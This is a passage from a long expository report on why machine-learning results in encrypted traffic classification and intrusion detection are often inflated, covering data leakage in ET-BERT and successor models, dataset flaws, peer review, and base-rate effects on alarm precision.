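Arp and colleagues also give a more detailed list of eight types of data snooping as a starting point for checking an experiment. The list includes computing statistics on the whole dataset and ignoring chronological order. It omits placing related samples on both sides of a split, so a researcher could have worked through it and still approved a per-packet split. The list does include deriving embeddings from the complete dataset. The ET-BERT experiments have this weakness too, because Lin and colleagues included ISCX-VPN in the pre-training data.

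### Android malware and the order of time

In Android malware research, random splits cause errors by mixing old and new apps. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) question whether published F1 scores of up to 0.99 mean that malware detection is solved, and argue that two biases commonly inflate such results.

Temporal bias comes from splitting data into training and test sets without regard to when each app appeared. Suppose a new malware family with 100 variants appears in June. Training on a random 80% of the data would give the detector about 80 of the variants, making the other 20 easy to recognise. A detector in use when the family appeared would have had no examples of it. Spatial bias comes from class proportions that differ from those in real use, usually because the test set contains too much malware.

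Pendlebury and colleagues turned both points into rules for designing experiments and applied them to three published detectors, using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. The DREBIN re-test by Arp and colleagues gives an idea of how much a related bias can inflate scores. F1 fell from 0.970 to 0.886 when all apps came from one store, and even the lower score is too high because the experiment did not account for time.

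Regular retraining may not be a sufficient remedy. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

Malware samples from the same family end up in both the training and test sets, just as packets from the same flow do in a per-packet split. But recognising further variants of a known family is useful, because they continue to circulate after analysts have labelled the first ones. Recognising the random numbers of a finished connection is not. The malware scores therefore overestimate performance on new families, while the per-packet scores give almost no indication of performance on new connections.

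### Vulnerable functions without their programs

Better splits cannot help when a benchmark's data lack the information needed for its task. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed five years of research on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning. Nine in ten papers defined the task as deciding whether a single function, a self-contained piece of a program, contained a security flaw. Risse and colleagues found that in almost all cases this cannot be decided without further context.

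A function that copies text into a 64-byte buffer is harmless if every caller checks the text's length first. If one caller does not, an attacker can overwrite memory. The function's code is identical in both cases, so a classifier that is given only the function cannot label both correctly. Huang and Yang calculated the same limit for identical flows with different labels.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), a review of security research with language models, describes tests in which detectors could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Detectors also kept top benchmark scores after researchers had removed the structure of the code. High scores must therefore come partly from something other than recognizing vulnerabilities.

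Identifying a website from one packet of ciphertext is also a poorly chosen task. Splitting the data by flow reveals the problem by lowering the score, but fixing it requires a different task, such as classifying whole flows.

### Intrusion-detection datasets

Intrusion detection has the same problems with datasets as traffic classification, and the two fields share some of their datasets. Intrusion detection benchmarks are often synthetic, with researchers staging the attacks themselves. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven highly cited benchmarks by hand. ("Smell" is a programmers' term for a sign of bad design, and NIDS stands for network intrusion detection system.) They point out that dataset designers make many subtle decisions that affect how useful the data are, and that others rarely check these decisions because network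 data are hard to examine.

*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* documents errors in how the creators of CIC-IDS-2017 staged attacks, computed features, described the data and assigned labels, and finds similar errors in the dataset's 2018 successor. Newer datasets are not necessarily more reliable. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) notes that researchers have recently published many, but that most users know little about them because hardly anyone has analysed them.

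Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, measured how such flaws can affect a model's score. They developed Trustee, which explains a trained model by building a decision tree that imitates it, using the model's answers instead of the true labels. Trustee repeats this many times on different samples, keeps the tree that agrees best with the others, and cuts it down to a few branches that an expert can read. Fidelity, the F1 score between the tree's answers and the model's, measures how well the tree imitates the model.

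Jacobs and colleagues used a decision tree to explain the predictions of nPrintML, an intrusion detector that treats every bit of the first five packet headers as a separate feature. The detector had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. The tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router on the path lowers by one. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter separated them. Different operating systems also start the counter at different values, which helped to tell one attack from another. Jacobs and colleagues then removed this field and other prominent ones, retraining the detector each time. With only the TCP options left, F1 was still 0.990.

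On 4,047 flows from a university campus, the original detector had an average F1 of 0.282. It missed every denial-of-service attack. It detected some port scans (attempts to find open services on a machine), but apparently by the absence of a second packet, and most scanners on campus sent a second packet.

The fall from 0.999 to 0.282 has several causes. The detector could no longer use its shortcuts, and the attacks differed from those in its training data. The labels also came from Suricata, a conventional intrusion-detection program, so "harmless" meant only that Suricata had raised no alarm. The original claim still does not hold, because a detector on a real network would also encounter attacks unlike those in its training data.

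A second experiment used Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back part of its memory. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 identified it perfectly, but the test data contained as few as three examples. In every example, the attacker had kept the connection open for a long time. Jacobs and colleagues staged 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each one, and the forest detected none of them.

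This result also exposes a weakness in Trustee. The extracted tree identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest packet, which was about the same in the new attacks. If the forest had followed the same rule, it would have detected them. The tree did not show how the forest would fail, even though its predictions had matched the forest's almost perfectly on the original data.

### What was known before the 2025 re-tests

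Jacobs and colleagues also examined a VPN detector trained on ISCX-VPN, one of the datasets in the ET-BERT paper. The detector was a neural network that read the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all of the detector's test decisions with a decision tree of three yes-or-no questions, each about a single byte.

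None of the three bytes is related to VPN encryption. All ordinary sessions in the dataset begin with an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN sessions lack one, so the same byte position holds different fields in the two classes. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 is the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In ordinary sessions, it is part of a hardware address and is usually larger than 17. Checking whether byte 49 is at most 17 therefore separates most VPN sessions from most ordinary ones.

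To check whether the network really used these bytes, Jacobs and colleagues altered parts of the test data:

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, so the network had other cues. The tree proves that a trivial rule can solve the benchmark, but not that the network uses that rule. Part of the drop to 0.734 in the last row may have other causes. The first 64 bytes contain only file information and packet headers, but the next 64 include the start of the payload. The researchers also did not retrain the network, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input. Even so, the drop is strong evidence that the network relied heavily on how the files had been put together.

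By the end of 2022, anyone working with ISCX-VPN could have known that a model can score nearly 100% on it without recognising VPN traffic. Arp and colleagues had already published a general warning about machine learning for security in 2020, and they credit Sommer and Paxson with a 2010 critical study of machine learning for intrusion detection.

This work did not make the specific fault in ET-BERT obvious. The model's input contained no Ethernet or IP header, so neither the shifted bytes nor the time-to-live field could have helped it. A careful reader might even have concluded that Lin and colleagues had dealt with the problem. But ET-BERT still combined a per-packet split with an input that included most of the TCP header, and Jacobs and colleagues had not examined that combination.

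In January 2025, eight months before Zhao and colleagues presented their re-test, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues judged nine published networking models, including ET-BERT and YaTC, and found none credible. They traced every failure to the training data. Their editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, was not peer reviewed, and it refers to a 2023 preprint on netFound for the details on the newer models. Several of these researchers had developed netFound, a competitor of ET-BERT and YaTC. The criticism was right about ET-BERT's single-packet scores, but readers had some reason to wait for independent evidence.

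### Pitfalls in research with language models

Most of the studies above deal with models trained for a single task. Evertz and colleagues, some of whom had compiled the original ten pitfalls, repeated the review of pitfalls for research on language models. They looked for nine pitfalls in the 72 papers that met their criteria at eight security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two of 15 reviewers read each paper. The table includes papers that the reviewers considered only partly or probably affected.

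| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | Closest match among the original ten |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity: the exact version is missing | 62 | None |
| Data leakage | 47 | Data snooping |
| Surrogate fallacy: findings on one model applied to others | 34 | None |
| Context truncation: the input is too long for the model | 24 | None |
| Prompt sensitivity: results depend on the wording | 23 | None |
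| Spurious correlations | 22 | Spurious correlations |
| Data poisoning: unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | Inappropriate threat model |
| Label errors by language models | 15 | Label inaccuracy |
| Model collapse: training on other models' output | 10 | None |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. The most common pitfall is a new one, not specifying the model version. A paper may say that it used "GPT-4", but this name covers several versions. When Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate-speech experiment with three of them, recall was 82%, 41% and 62%. Traffic researchers who train and publish their own models can avoid this problem.

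About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than 512 tokens, the limit of some models in the reviewed papers, so truncation may remove the flaw from the model's input. This problem, context truncation, is less new than the table suggests. Arp and colleagues had already criticised VulDeePecker for cutting code to 50 tokens, but they classified it as label inaccuracy.

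The figures do not show whether leakage has become less common. It affected 73% of the older papers and 65% of the newer ones, but 27 of the 47 newer cases are only probable, usually because the test data were online before the model's training ended. Counting only definite and partial cases, leakage affected 28% of the newer papers. The earlier reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so neither the 65% nor the 28% is comparable with their 73%.

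Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding test samples to a model's training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11 on three vulnerability datasets, and F1 kept rising almost in proportion to the amount added. A per-packet split leaks less about each test sample, because it reveals other packets from the same flow rather than the sample itself. But it leaks information about nearly every test sample, which helps to explain why its effect was so much larger.

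Evertz and colleagues also checked whether seven existing language models had memorised PrimeVul, a public vulnerability dataset. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them correctly. They consider this strong evidence against leakage, but a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

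## Why peer review accepted the results and how the field responded

Lin and colleagues presented ET-BERT at the ACM Web Conference in April 2022, and Zhao and colleagues presented their re-test at SIGCOMM nearly three and a half years later. In between, reviewers at several conferences accepted papers reporting high scores for other models on many of the same datasets. Some of the evidence against ET-BERT's results was in the published paper, but the rest was in the code or in data that nobody outside the ET-BERT team could check.

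### From publication to re-test

The first notable successor was YaTC, which Zhao, Zhan and colleagues presented in *Yet Another Traffic Classifier* at AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, in 2023. (This Zhao is not the Zhao of the re-test.) They doubted part of ET-BERT's design, arguing that traffic bytes have no clear units of meaning, so it is unreasonable to build a vocabulary from them as if they were words. They also described encrypted payloads as full of incomprehensible information and limited their model to 240 payload bytes per packet. But they drew no conclusion about whether ET-BERT's published scores were plausible, and they reported beating the state of the art on five datasets "by a large margin".

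NetMamba followed in 2024 at ICNP, a conference on network protocols. At AAAI in 2025, Chen, Han and colleagues, in *MIETT*, added a model that analyses relationships between the packets of a flow and builds on ET-BERT's released weights. The four models prepared their data as follows:

| Model | Venue | Unit assigned to training or test | Identifiers removed or scrambled | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
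| ET-BERT | ACM Web Conference 2022 | Packets, in the single-packet version | Ethernet and IP headers, ports | Partly the same datasets as the tests |
| YaTC | AAAI 2023 | Unknown | Ethernet header, addresses, ports | The same datasets as the tests |
| NetMamba | ICNP 2024 | Flows | Addresses, ports | The same datasets as the tests |
| MIETT | AAAI 2025 | Flows | Addresses, ports | Only the training parts of the test datasets |

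The critiques came in 2025. Wickramasinghe and colleagues published theirs at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, and the SIGCOMM re-test followed in September.

Splitting by flow predates 2025. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, PERT used a per-flow split in 2020. PERT was the closest predecessor of ET-BERT and one of the models that Lin and colleagues compared with ET-BERT. Of the eight earlier models in the survey, four used a per-packet split and three used a per-flow split, while YaTC's procedure could not be determined.

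### What reviewers could see in the ET-BERT paper

In the one paragraph describing their data, Lin and colleagues wrote that they randomly selected at most 500 flows and 5,000 packets per class, then divided each dataset 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. They did not mention keeping packets from the same flow in the same set. The paragraph also lists the header fields they deleted, and the TCP sequence number is not among them. A reviewer who put these details together could have suspected the leak but not been sure of it.

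The results tables contained a stronger warning. Lin and colleagues explained that the five-packet version was meant for "fairly and objectively comparing" ET-BERT with other methods, and the single-packet version for testing it on finer-grained data. These are the macro-F1 scores they reported, in per cent, with the best earlier method on each dataset:

| Dataset | Best earlier method | ET-BERT, five packets | ET-BERT, single packet |
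|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Platform (iOS) | 95.8 (PERT) | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| Cross-Platform (Android) | 87.0 (FlowPrint) | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| ISCX-VPN, service | 93.7 (PERT) | 97.3 | 98.9 |
| ISCX-VPN, application | 97.7 (Deep Packet) | 73.1 | 99.4 |
| ISCX-Tor | 94.8 (TSCRNN) | 58.9 | 99.2 |
| USTC-TFC | 99.1 (PERT) | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 87.4 (PERT) | 94.3 | 97.4 |

The version intended for fair comparison scored 25 points below an older method on the ISCX-VPN applications and 36 points below it on Tor. Lin and colleagues nevertheless claimed the best result on both datasets by using whichever version scored higher. They did the same in the abstract, citing the single-packet version for ISCX-VPN and CSTNET-TLS1.3 and the five-packet version for Android apps. Anyone could have noticed this by comparing the abstract with the tables, even without knowing anything about TCP.

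The table also partly supports ET-BERT. The five-packet version beat every earlier method on the other five datasets, and on CSTNET-TLS1.3 it led by almost seven points. Shared flows cannot explain that lead, because each sample was a whole flow. A reviewer could reasonably have found the model promising and asked Lin and colleagues to withdraw the single-packet claims.

### What was only in the code or the data

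Zhao and colleagues found a filter in ET-BERT's code that the ET-BERT paper does not mention. It removes every packet shorter than 80 bytes. A TCP packet that only acknowledges received data is usually 54 to 66 bytes long, including its Ethernet header, so the filter removes nearly all of these. They object that this changes the task, since a classifier in use would also receive short packets.

The filter matters for anyone repeating the experiment, but it probably did not produce the high score. Zhao and colleagues kept short packets in their benchmark, and with a per-packet split ET-BERT still reached 97.4% on TLS-120, the same accuracy as in the original paper.

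The code was also the only source for some details of other models. The researchers had to infer from netFound's code that its developers had reported micro-F1. NetMamba's developers discarded rare classes and limited common ones without reporting the thresholds.

A gap in the released data may be more serious. Lin and colleagues labeled CSTNET-TLS1.3 using the SNI, which they wrote remained accessible, but the public files omit the Client Hello that contains it. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has confirmed whether the original experiment also omitted the Client Hello. If the experiment included it, the five-packet version may have received the server's name as input.

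This would help to explain why other groups have not come close to the original score. Five groups have now reported a macro-F1 for a fully retrained ET-BERT on whole flows from this dataset:

| Source | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (2022) | 94.3 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 60.0 |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | 59.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | 51.5 |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | 36.9 |

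The last row comes from *Traffic-CBM* (Jin, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a classifier designed to be easier to interpret. The groups trained their models and filtered their data differently, so these aren't exact replications. For instance, Zhao and colleagues balanced the classes in the training data, which lowered their score. Even so, the highest of the four later results is 34 points below the original. The cause remains unknown because outsiders cannot obtain the original input.

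### Did authors repeat the earlier set-up to stay comparable?

Researchers who propose a new model need scores that readers can compare with older ones, so they have a reason to keep a flawed procedure. MIETT is a documented example of reuse. Chen and colleagues took their prepared data and the scores of all competing models from NetBench, an existing collection. They also adopted ET-BERT's two-byte units and kept its pre-trained weights frozen during their own pre-training.

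The scores they copied contain an obvious anomaly. On ISCX-VPN, three different neural networks (Datanet, Deep Packet and TSCRNN) all have an accuracy of 69.18% and an F1 of 13.63%. A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a classifier always answers with the most common class, and that class makes up a share p of the test data, its accuracy is p. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) for that class and zero for every other, so with C classes

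macro-F1 = 2p / (C(1 + p))

For p = 0.6918 and six classes, this gives 13.63%. The three networks had almost certainly learned only which class was the largest. The same formula reproduces the F1 of 9.50% that Datanet and Deep Packet scored on the Tor dataset, which has seven classes and on which their accuracy was 49.81%.

Chen and colleagues noticed that these models favoured the dominant classes and concluded that traditional deep learning struggles to generalise, although failed training runs are a simpler explanation. Deep Packet had scored 93.2% on the ISCX-VPN service task in the ET-BERT paper, though with different classes and data preparation. MIETT's lead over the older networks therefore means very little. Its lead over ET-BERT and YaTC, which did learn, is more informative.

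Comparability explains less than it seems to, however, because the papers don't share a test set. The number of flows taken from ISCX-VPN ranges from 2,259 in the Traffic-CBM application task to 311,390 in MIETT. Lin and colleagues used 2,329 for applications, and the paper introducing NetCoFi, a newer model, used 48,456. The number of classes also varies. Most of these papers share only the name of the dataset and the 8:1:1 ratio, so their scores were never strictly comparable.

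Reuse is therefore documented, but the claim that reviewers demanded it is only an inference. netFound and NetMamba departed from ET-BERT's procedure by using per-flow splits, and NetMamba was still published.

### Did reviewers reward high scores?

The papers advertise their benchmark results in their abstracts. The ET-BERT abstract lists three F1 scores and the improvement in each. YaTC's abstract claims better results than the state of the art, and in the abstract of *MIETT*, Chen and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance "across five datasets". That last claim was published even though the paper's own table contradicts it for Tor, where YaTC beat MIETT on both accuracy (97.4% against 96.6%) and F1 (85.1% against 82.2%).

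This is evidence of how authors present their work and what reviewers accept. We can plausibly infer that the scores were the reason for acceptance, but the evidence doesn't show it. Testing that would require rejected papers for comparison, or an experiment in which reviewers judged the same manuscript with different results.

Peer review can also favor flawed results even when reviewers are unbiased. Suppose 20 groups try similar models, and two of them make a data-splitting error that raises accuracy from 60% to 97%. If conferences mostly accept work that beats the previous best, those two groups are much more likely to be published than the other 18. Their scores then become the new standard, which experiments with correct splits can't reach.

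### Did reviewers lack the necessary knowledge?

Spotting the leak requires knowledge of both networking and machine learning. Network engineers know that TCP numbers stay close together within a connection, and machine-learning researchers know not to split related samples between training and test data. Lin and colleagues published at a web conference, and the YaTC and MIETT papers appeared at a conference where few reviewers are likely to specialise in network protocols.

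A network specialist might have asked whether the payloads used to test MIETT were actually encrypted. Chen and colleagues tested the model on headers and payloads separately. On iOS apps, payloads alone gave an F1 of 55.3% and headers alone 41.7%, and they concluded that payload-based methods are superior for encrypted traffic. But Wickramasinghe and colleagues later found no encryption in about 70% of the sessions in the Cross-Platform dataset, which contains these apps, so the payloads may have been useful because much of their content was readable.

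NetMamba appeared at a networking conference and used a per-flow split. That fits the explanation, but one paper is weak evidence. Nobody outside the conferences knows who reviewed these papers or what the reviewers wrote, so the role of their expertise is also an inference.

Leakage is also common in other fields, which suggests that unfamiliarity with networks is at most part of the problem. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The per-packet split falls under one of their categories, dependence between training and test samples. In a case study on predicting civil wars, they found that complex models lost their apparent advantage over much older statistical methods once the errors were corrected.

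Medical researchers did no better during the COVID-19 pandemic. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19*, screened 2,212 studies from 2020 and examined 62 in detail. They judged none of the models suitable for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Their search included preprints, so the finding reflects the quality of the literature more than the performance of peer review. Still, these problems occurred in a field with a long tradition of rules for clinical studies.

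Even reviewers with suitable expertise often disagree. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were repeated. A flawed paper can therefore be accepted on resubmission even if most reviewers would notice the flaw.

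### Do re-tests earn too little credit?

The 2025 critiques are partial evidence against this explanation, since both appeared at conferences that researchers regard as among the best in their fields, and other researchers have cited and built on them.

Besides re-testing earlier results, Wickramasinghe and colleagues contributed the CipherSpectrum dataset, and Zhao and colleagues contributed the Pcap-Encoder model. These additions may have made publication easier, but they also made the work much larger than a check of the ET-BERT result required. A researcher with the released data could have quickly compared the two splits for ET-BERT alone.

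The long delay is consistent with the idea that such a short check would have earned researchers little credit, but it could also mean that few people suspected a problem. As with the rewards for high scores, the missing evidence is about unpublished work, such as failed replications that researchers abandoned.

### What four papers did after the critiques

Newer papers give some indication of whether practice has changed. These four from 2026 each propose or test classifiers, and form a small, non-random sample:

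| Paper | Split | Identifiers | Simple methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, NetCoFi | By flow; whole recordings apart on one of six datasets | Addresses and ports cleared in a separate strict test | AppScanner, FlowPrint |
| Jin and colleagues, Traffic-CBM | By flow | Addresses and ports removed; SNI also removed from CipherSpectrum | AppScanner |
| Liu and colleagues, AlignTraffic | By flow | Addresses and ports masked | Decision trees |
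| Nguyen-Huu and colleagues, Cobalt Strike detection | By recording | Address removed, server fingerprint kept in some models | Random forests |

None of the four papers relies on a per-packet split for its main result, and all include a method that doesn't use a neural network. Both practices improve on the ET-BERT paper's headline results, although PERT and NetMamba had already avoided per-packet splits for their main results. Only Nguyen-Huu and colleagues kept training and test data in separate recordings throughout. The other three papers didn't test their main results on servers absent from training, a condition under which Sharma and colleagues' network scored 19 points lower on backbone traffic.

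NetCoFi shows that a critique can influence a study without changing its main claim. Ma and colleagues discuss the danger of packet-level splits and include a strict test that closely resembles the SIGCOMM procedure, with the same two tasks, balanced training data and a test set in its natural proportions. But the abstract omits the strict test and bases its claim of state-of-the-art performance on the main comparison.

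NetCoFi's lead over YaTC in accuracy on the 120-site dataset depends heavily on which comparison one reads:

| Comparison | NetCoFi (%) | YaTC (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, all models trained from random weights | 85.4 | 60.3 | 25.0 |
| Main, all models pre-trained on the same data | 91.0 | 89.0 | 2.0 |
| Strict test | 78.2 | 77.3 | 0.9 |

In the strict test on ISCX-VPN applications, NetCoFi's macro-F1 on whole flows was 49.3%, below YaTC (52.6%) and ET-BERT (52.5%). In their discussion, Ma and colleagues mention only NetCoFi's gains over NetMamba on the other task.

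Their experiments also fill a gap in the SIGCOMM study, which had compared pre-trained and random weights only for ET-BERT with a per-packet split. On whole flows from the same 120 sites, pre-training raised YaTC's macro-F1 from 55.3% to 87.6% and ET-BERT's from 52.9% to 59.1%. Pre-training can evidently help some models even when they cannot exploit shared flows. How far this benefit would extend to unfamiliar traffic depends on whether the pre-training data overlapped with the test datasets.

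### When the simple baseline disagrees with itself

Including a simple method is useful only if researchers run it properly. Two of the four papers tested the same older methods on CipherSpectrum, the fully encrypted dataset, and got radically different results. Both AppScanner and FS-Net, a neural network from 2019, work from packet sizes. The macro-F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Ma and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
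|---|---|---|
| AppScanner | 6.0 | 95.5 |
| FS-Net | 5.0 | 98.0 |
| ET-BERT | 31.0 | 39.0 |
| YaTC | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| NetMamba | 44.8 | 34.4 |
| The paper's own model | 45.2 | 96.0 |

The two groups broadly agree about the models that read bytes but differ by about 90 points on the two methods that use packet sizes. Jin and colleagues used a single-cipher part of the dataset with about a third as many flows, but their scores for both methods were nearly as high when they mixed the ciphers (93.2% for AppScanner and 97.2% for FS-Net).

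The choice of flows probably doesn't account for such a gap. Ma and colleagues may have given the size-based methods only the first five packets, the same input their own model uses. Either group may also have made an error in its experiment. If the higher scores are right, the best result in NetCoFi's table is about 50 points below what a random forest from 2016 can achieve.

Traffic-CBM beat AppScanner by half a point on the single-cipher data and by a tenth of a point on the mixed data, and FS-Net beat it on both. Jin and colleagues suggest that their results show the model can capture fine-grained patterns in bytes. In their tests, however, bytes alone gave an F1 of 39.1%, while flow statistics and packet sequences without bytes gave 82.2%. They acknowledge that their model is not the most accurate on every dataset and present interpretability as its main benefit.

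### How the ET-BERT group has responded

The README in ET-BERT's public code repository does not mention the 2025 critiques. Its example for training a classifier still uses the packet-level files from CSTNET-TLS1.3, which are already divided into training, validation and test sets. The instructions include no warning about this split.

This does not mean that Lin and colleagues reject the criticism. A README mostly contains instructions for installation and use, and in theirs they invite readers to report incorrect or outdated content. They also deserve credit for releasing the code, the trained model and an anonymised version of their data. Without these, other researchers could not have found the 80-byte filter or tested the model with a different split.

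In the original paper, Lin and colleagues warned that changes in internet services over time would challenge a model trained on fixed data, and that an attacker could plant a hidden weakness by manipulating the pre-training data. Neither warning concerns the leak, but in the first they anticipated the loss of accuracy that other groups went on to measure on later traffic.

### Which reforms would have caught the error

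Many security conferences now offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check whether a paper's code and data are available and produce the reported results. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined nearly 750 papers on machine learning and security from leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. The share with available code and data did not change significantly after conferences introduced artifact evaluation. Code that had passed evaluation worked more often than code that hadn't, though researchers with better code may also be more willing to submit it.

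ET-BERT would probably have passed artifact evaluation, since Zhao and colleagues reproduced its published accuracy with a per-packet split. The conclusion Lin and colleagues drew from that accuracy is still wrong. The evaluation would have helped indirectly by making the code easier to examine, but it would have taken volunteers many hours.

A checklist takes less work, but it needs the right questions. Lin and colleagues could have answered yes in good faith if asked whether they had prevented leakage, because they had deleted addresses and ports for that purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors complete a "model info sheet", in which they justify the absence of each type of leakage. For traffic, the most useful questions would be which unit the researchers assigned to training or test data, and what else the training units have in common with the test units. Authors could answer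 in two sentences, and reviewers would not have to search the code.

Zhao and colleagues recommend looking for shortcuts, checking the data for leakage, testing the encoder while it is frozen, and comparing its computational demands and accuracy with those of simple methods. The frozen-encoder test applies only to claims about pre-trained representations.

A required baseline would have been the most direct test of ET-BERT's central claim. If Lin and colleagues had trained a random forest on header fields with the same per-packet split, it would probably have scored above 90% without any ciphertext, as it did in the re-test. Training one takes seconds or minutes. Required baselines may be poorly tuned, however, because researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method. Reviewers could at least reject baselines that do no better than always naming the largest class, which they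 can detect by applying the formula above to two numbers in a table.

For errors that get through anyway, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a separate conference track in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. It would give researchers a respected place to publish challenges to earlier work without also having to invent a new model. Such a track could have shortened the long wait for a re-test of ET-BERT, but there are no conference data yet on how well it would work.

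It would also need careful reviewers of its own, since the SIGCOMM study and the one by Sharma and colleagues both identified real problems but overstated their size. The criticized authors would need a chance to respond before publication, which takes time, and conferences already struggle to find enough qualified reviewers for new work.

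## How far claims about AI network defence can be trusted

Unlike reviewers, who can ask for another experiment, a company choosing a network defence product usually has only the vendor's figures. It must use them to work out how the product would perform on its own traffic. To do that, it also needs the base rate (the share of traffic that is malicious), which most benchmarks leave out.

### Why a 99% detector is wrong about most of its alarms

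Suppose a network carries one million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Its accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.

Let π be the malicious share of traffic, d the share of malicious flows the detector catches, and f the share of harmless flows it wrongly flags. Then the share of alarms that are right is

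precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so f has to be about as small as πd. With one malicious flow in 10,000, that is roughly 0.01%. These are the results for other false-alarm rates on the same network:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right, detector catches 99% | Alarms that are right, detector catches 50% |
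|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 83% |

At 0.01%, a small team could probably look at every alarm. The last column shows that missing half the attacks lowers precision much less than a tenfold rise in false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for an office with a few dozen computers. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion record would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson also assumed that a security officer would soon ignore a system whose alarms were wrong half the time. He based this on studies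 of power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment with intrusion detection.

Benchmarks obscure the problem because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Malicious flows made up 55.1% of the Cobalt Strike dataset. At that proportion, 99.2% of alarms from the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct.

The calculation is too pessimistic for some products because it treats every flow as a separate decision. An infected computer contacts its controller repeatedly, so a detector can miss most of the flows and still find the infection. False alarms cluster too. A harmless backup program might trigger thousands, which an analyst could silence with one rule.

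### What Cisco measured

In June 2017 Cisco announced Encrypted Traffic Analytics, a product that looks for malware in encrypted traffic without decrypting it. The company claimed an accuracy of more than 99%, according to *Cisco Malware Detection* (Kelly, 2017). Cisco's David Goeckeler wrote that the inventors had shown him "four nines of accuracy" in their test cases.

The company's researchers had published details a year earlier in *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)* (Anderson, Paul and McGrew, 2016). The paper compared 225,740 TLS flows from malware with 225,000 from a company network that had about 500 active users. Each malware sample ran for five minutes in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing suspicious programs. A simple linear classifier used packet sizes and timing, counts of byte values, and the readable part of the TLS handshake, such as the encryption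 methods the client offers.

| Features | Accuracy (%) | Malware caught at the strict setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, timing and byte counts | 98.9 | 1.3 |
| Handshake | 98.2 | 63.8 |
| All of these | 99.6 | 92.8 |

When allowed only one false alarm for every 10,000 true ones, the classifier in the first row caught almost nothing, although its accuracy was within a point of the best classifier's. Buyers could not tell the two apart from an advertisement that gave only accuracy. Most of the difference between them came from the readable handshake, so the result is not a claim that the classifier can read ciphertext.

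The strict setting is also less strict than it sounds, because half of the test flows were malicious. The classifier caught 92.8% of the malware, which gave about 209,500 true alarms. With that many true alarms, the setting permits 21 false alarms among 225,000 harmless flows, a false-alarm rate of 0.009%. On the network with 100 malicious flows in a million, the same classifier would raise about 93 true alarms and 93 false alarms a day.

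Anderson and colleagues found a shortcut in their own data. Their sandbox ran Windows XP, while most machines on the company network ran Windows 7. About 40% of the malware flows offered the default list of encryption methods from Windows XP, compared with 0.4% of the company's flows. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising an old operating system. When the researchers repeated the test without these flows, accuracy stayed at 99.6%, but the share of malware caught at the strict setting fell from 92.8% to 87.2%.

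This control is better than those in most traffic papers of the period, but it removes only one trace of the sandbox. All the malware still came from one source and all the harmless traffic from another, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, and the sandbox may have left other traces in timing or packet sizes.

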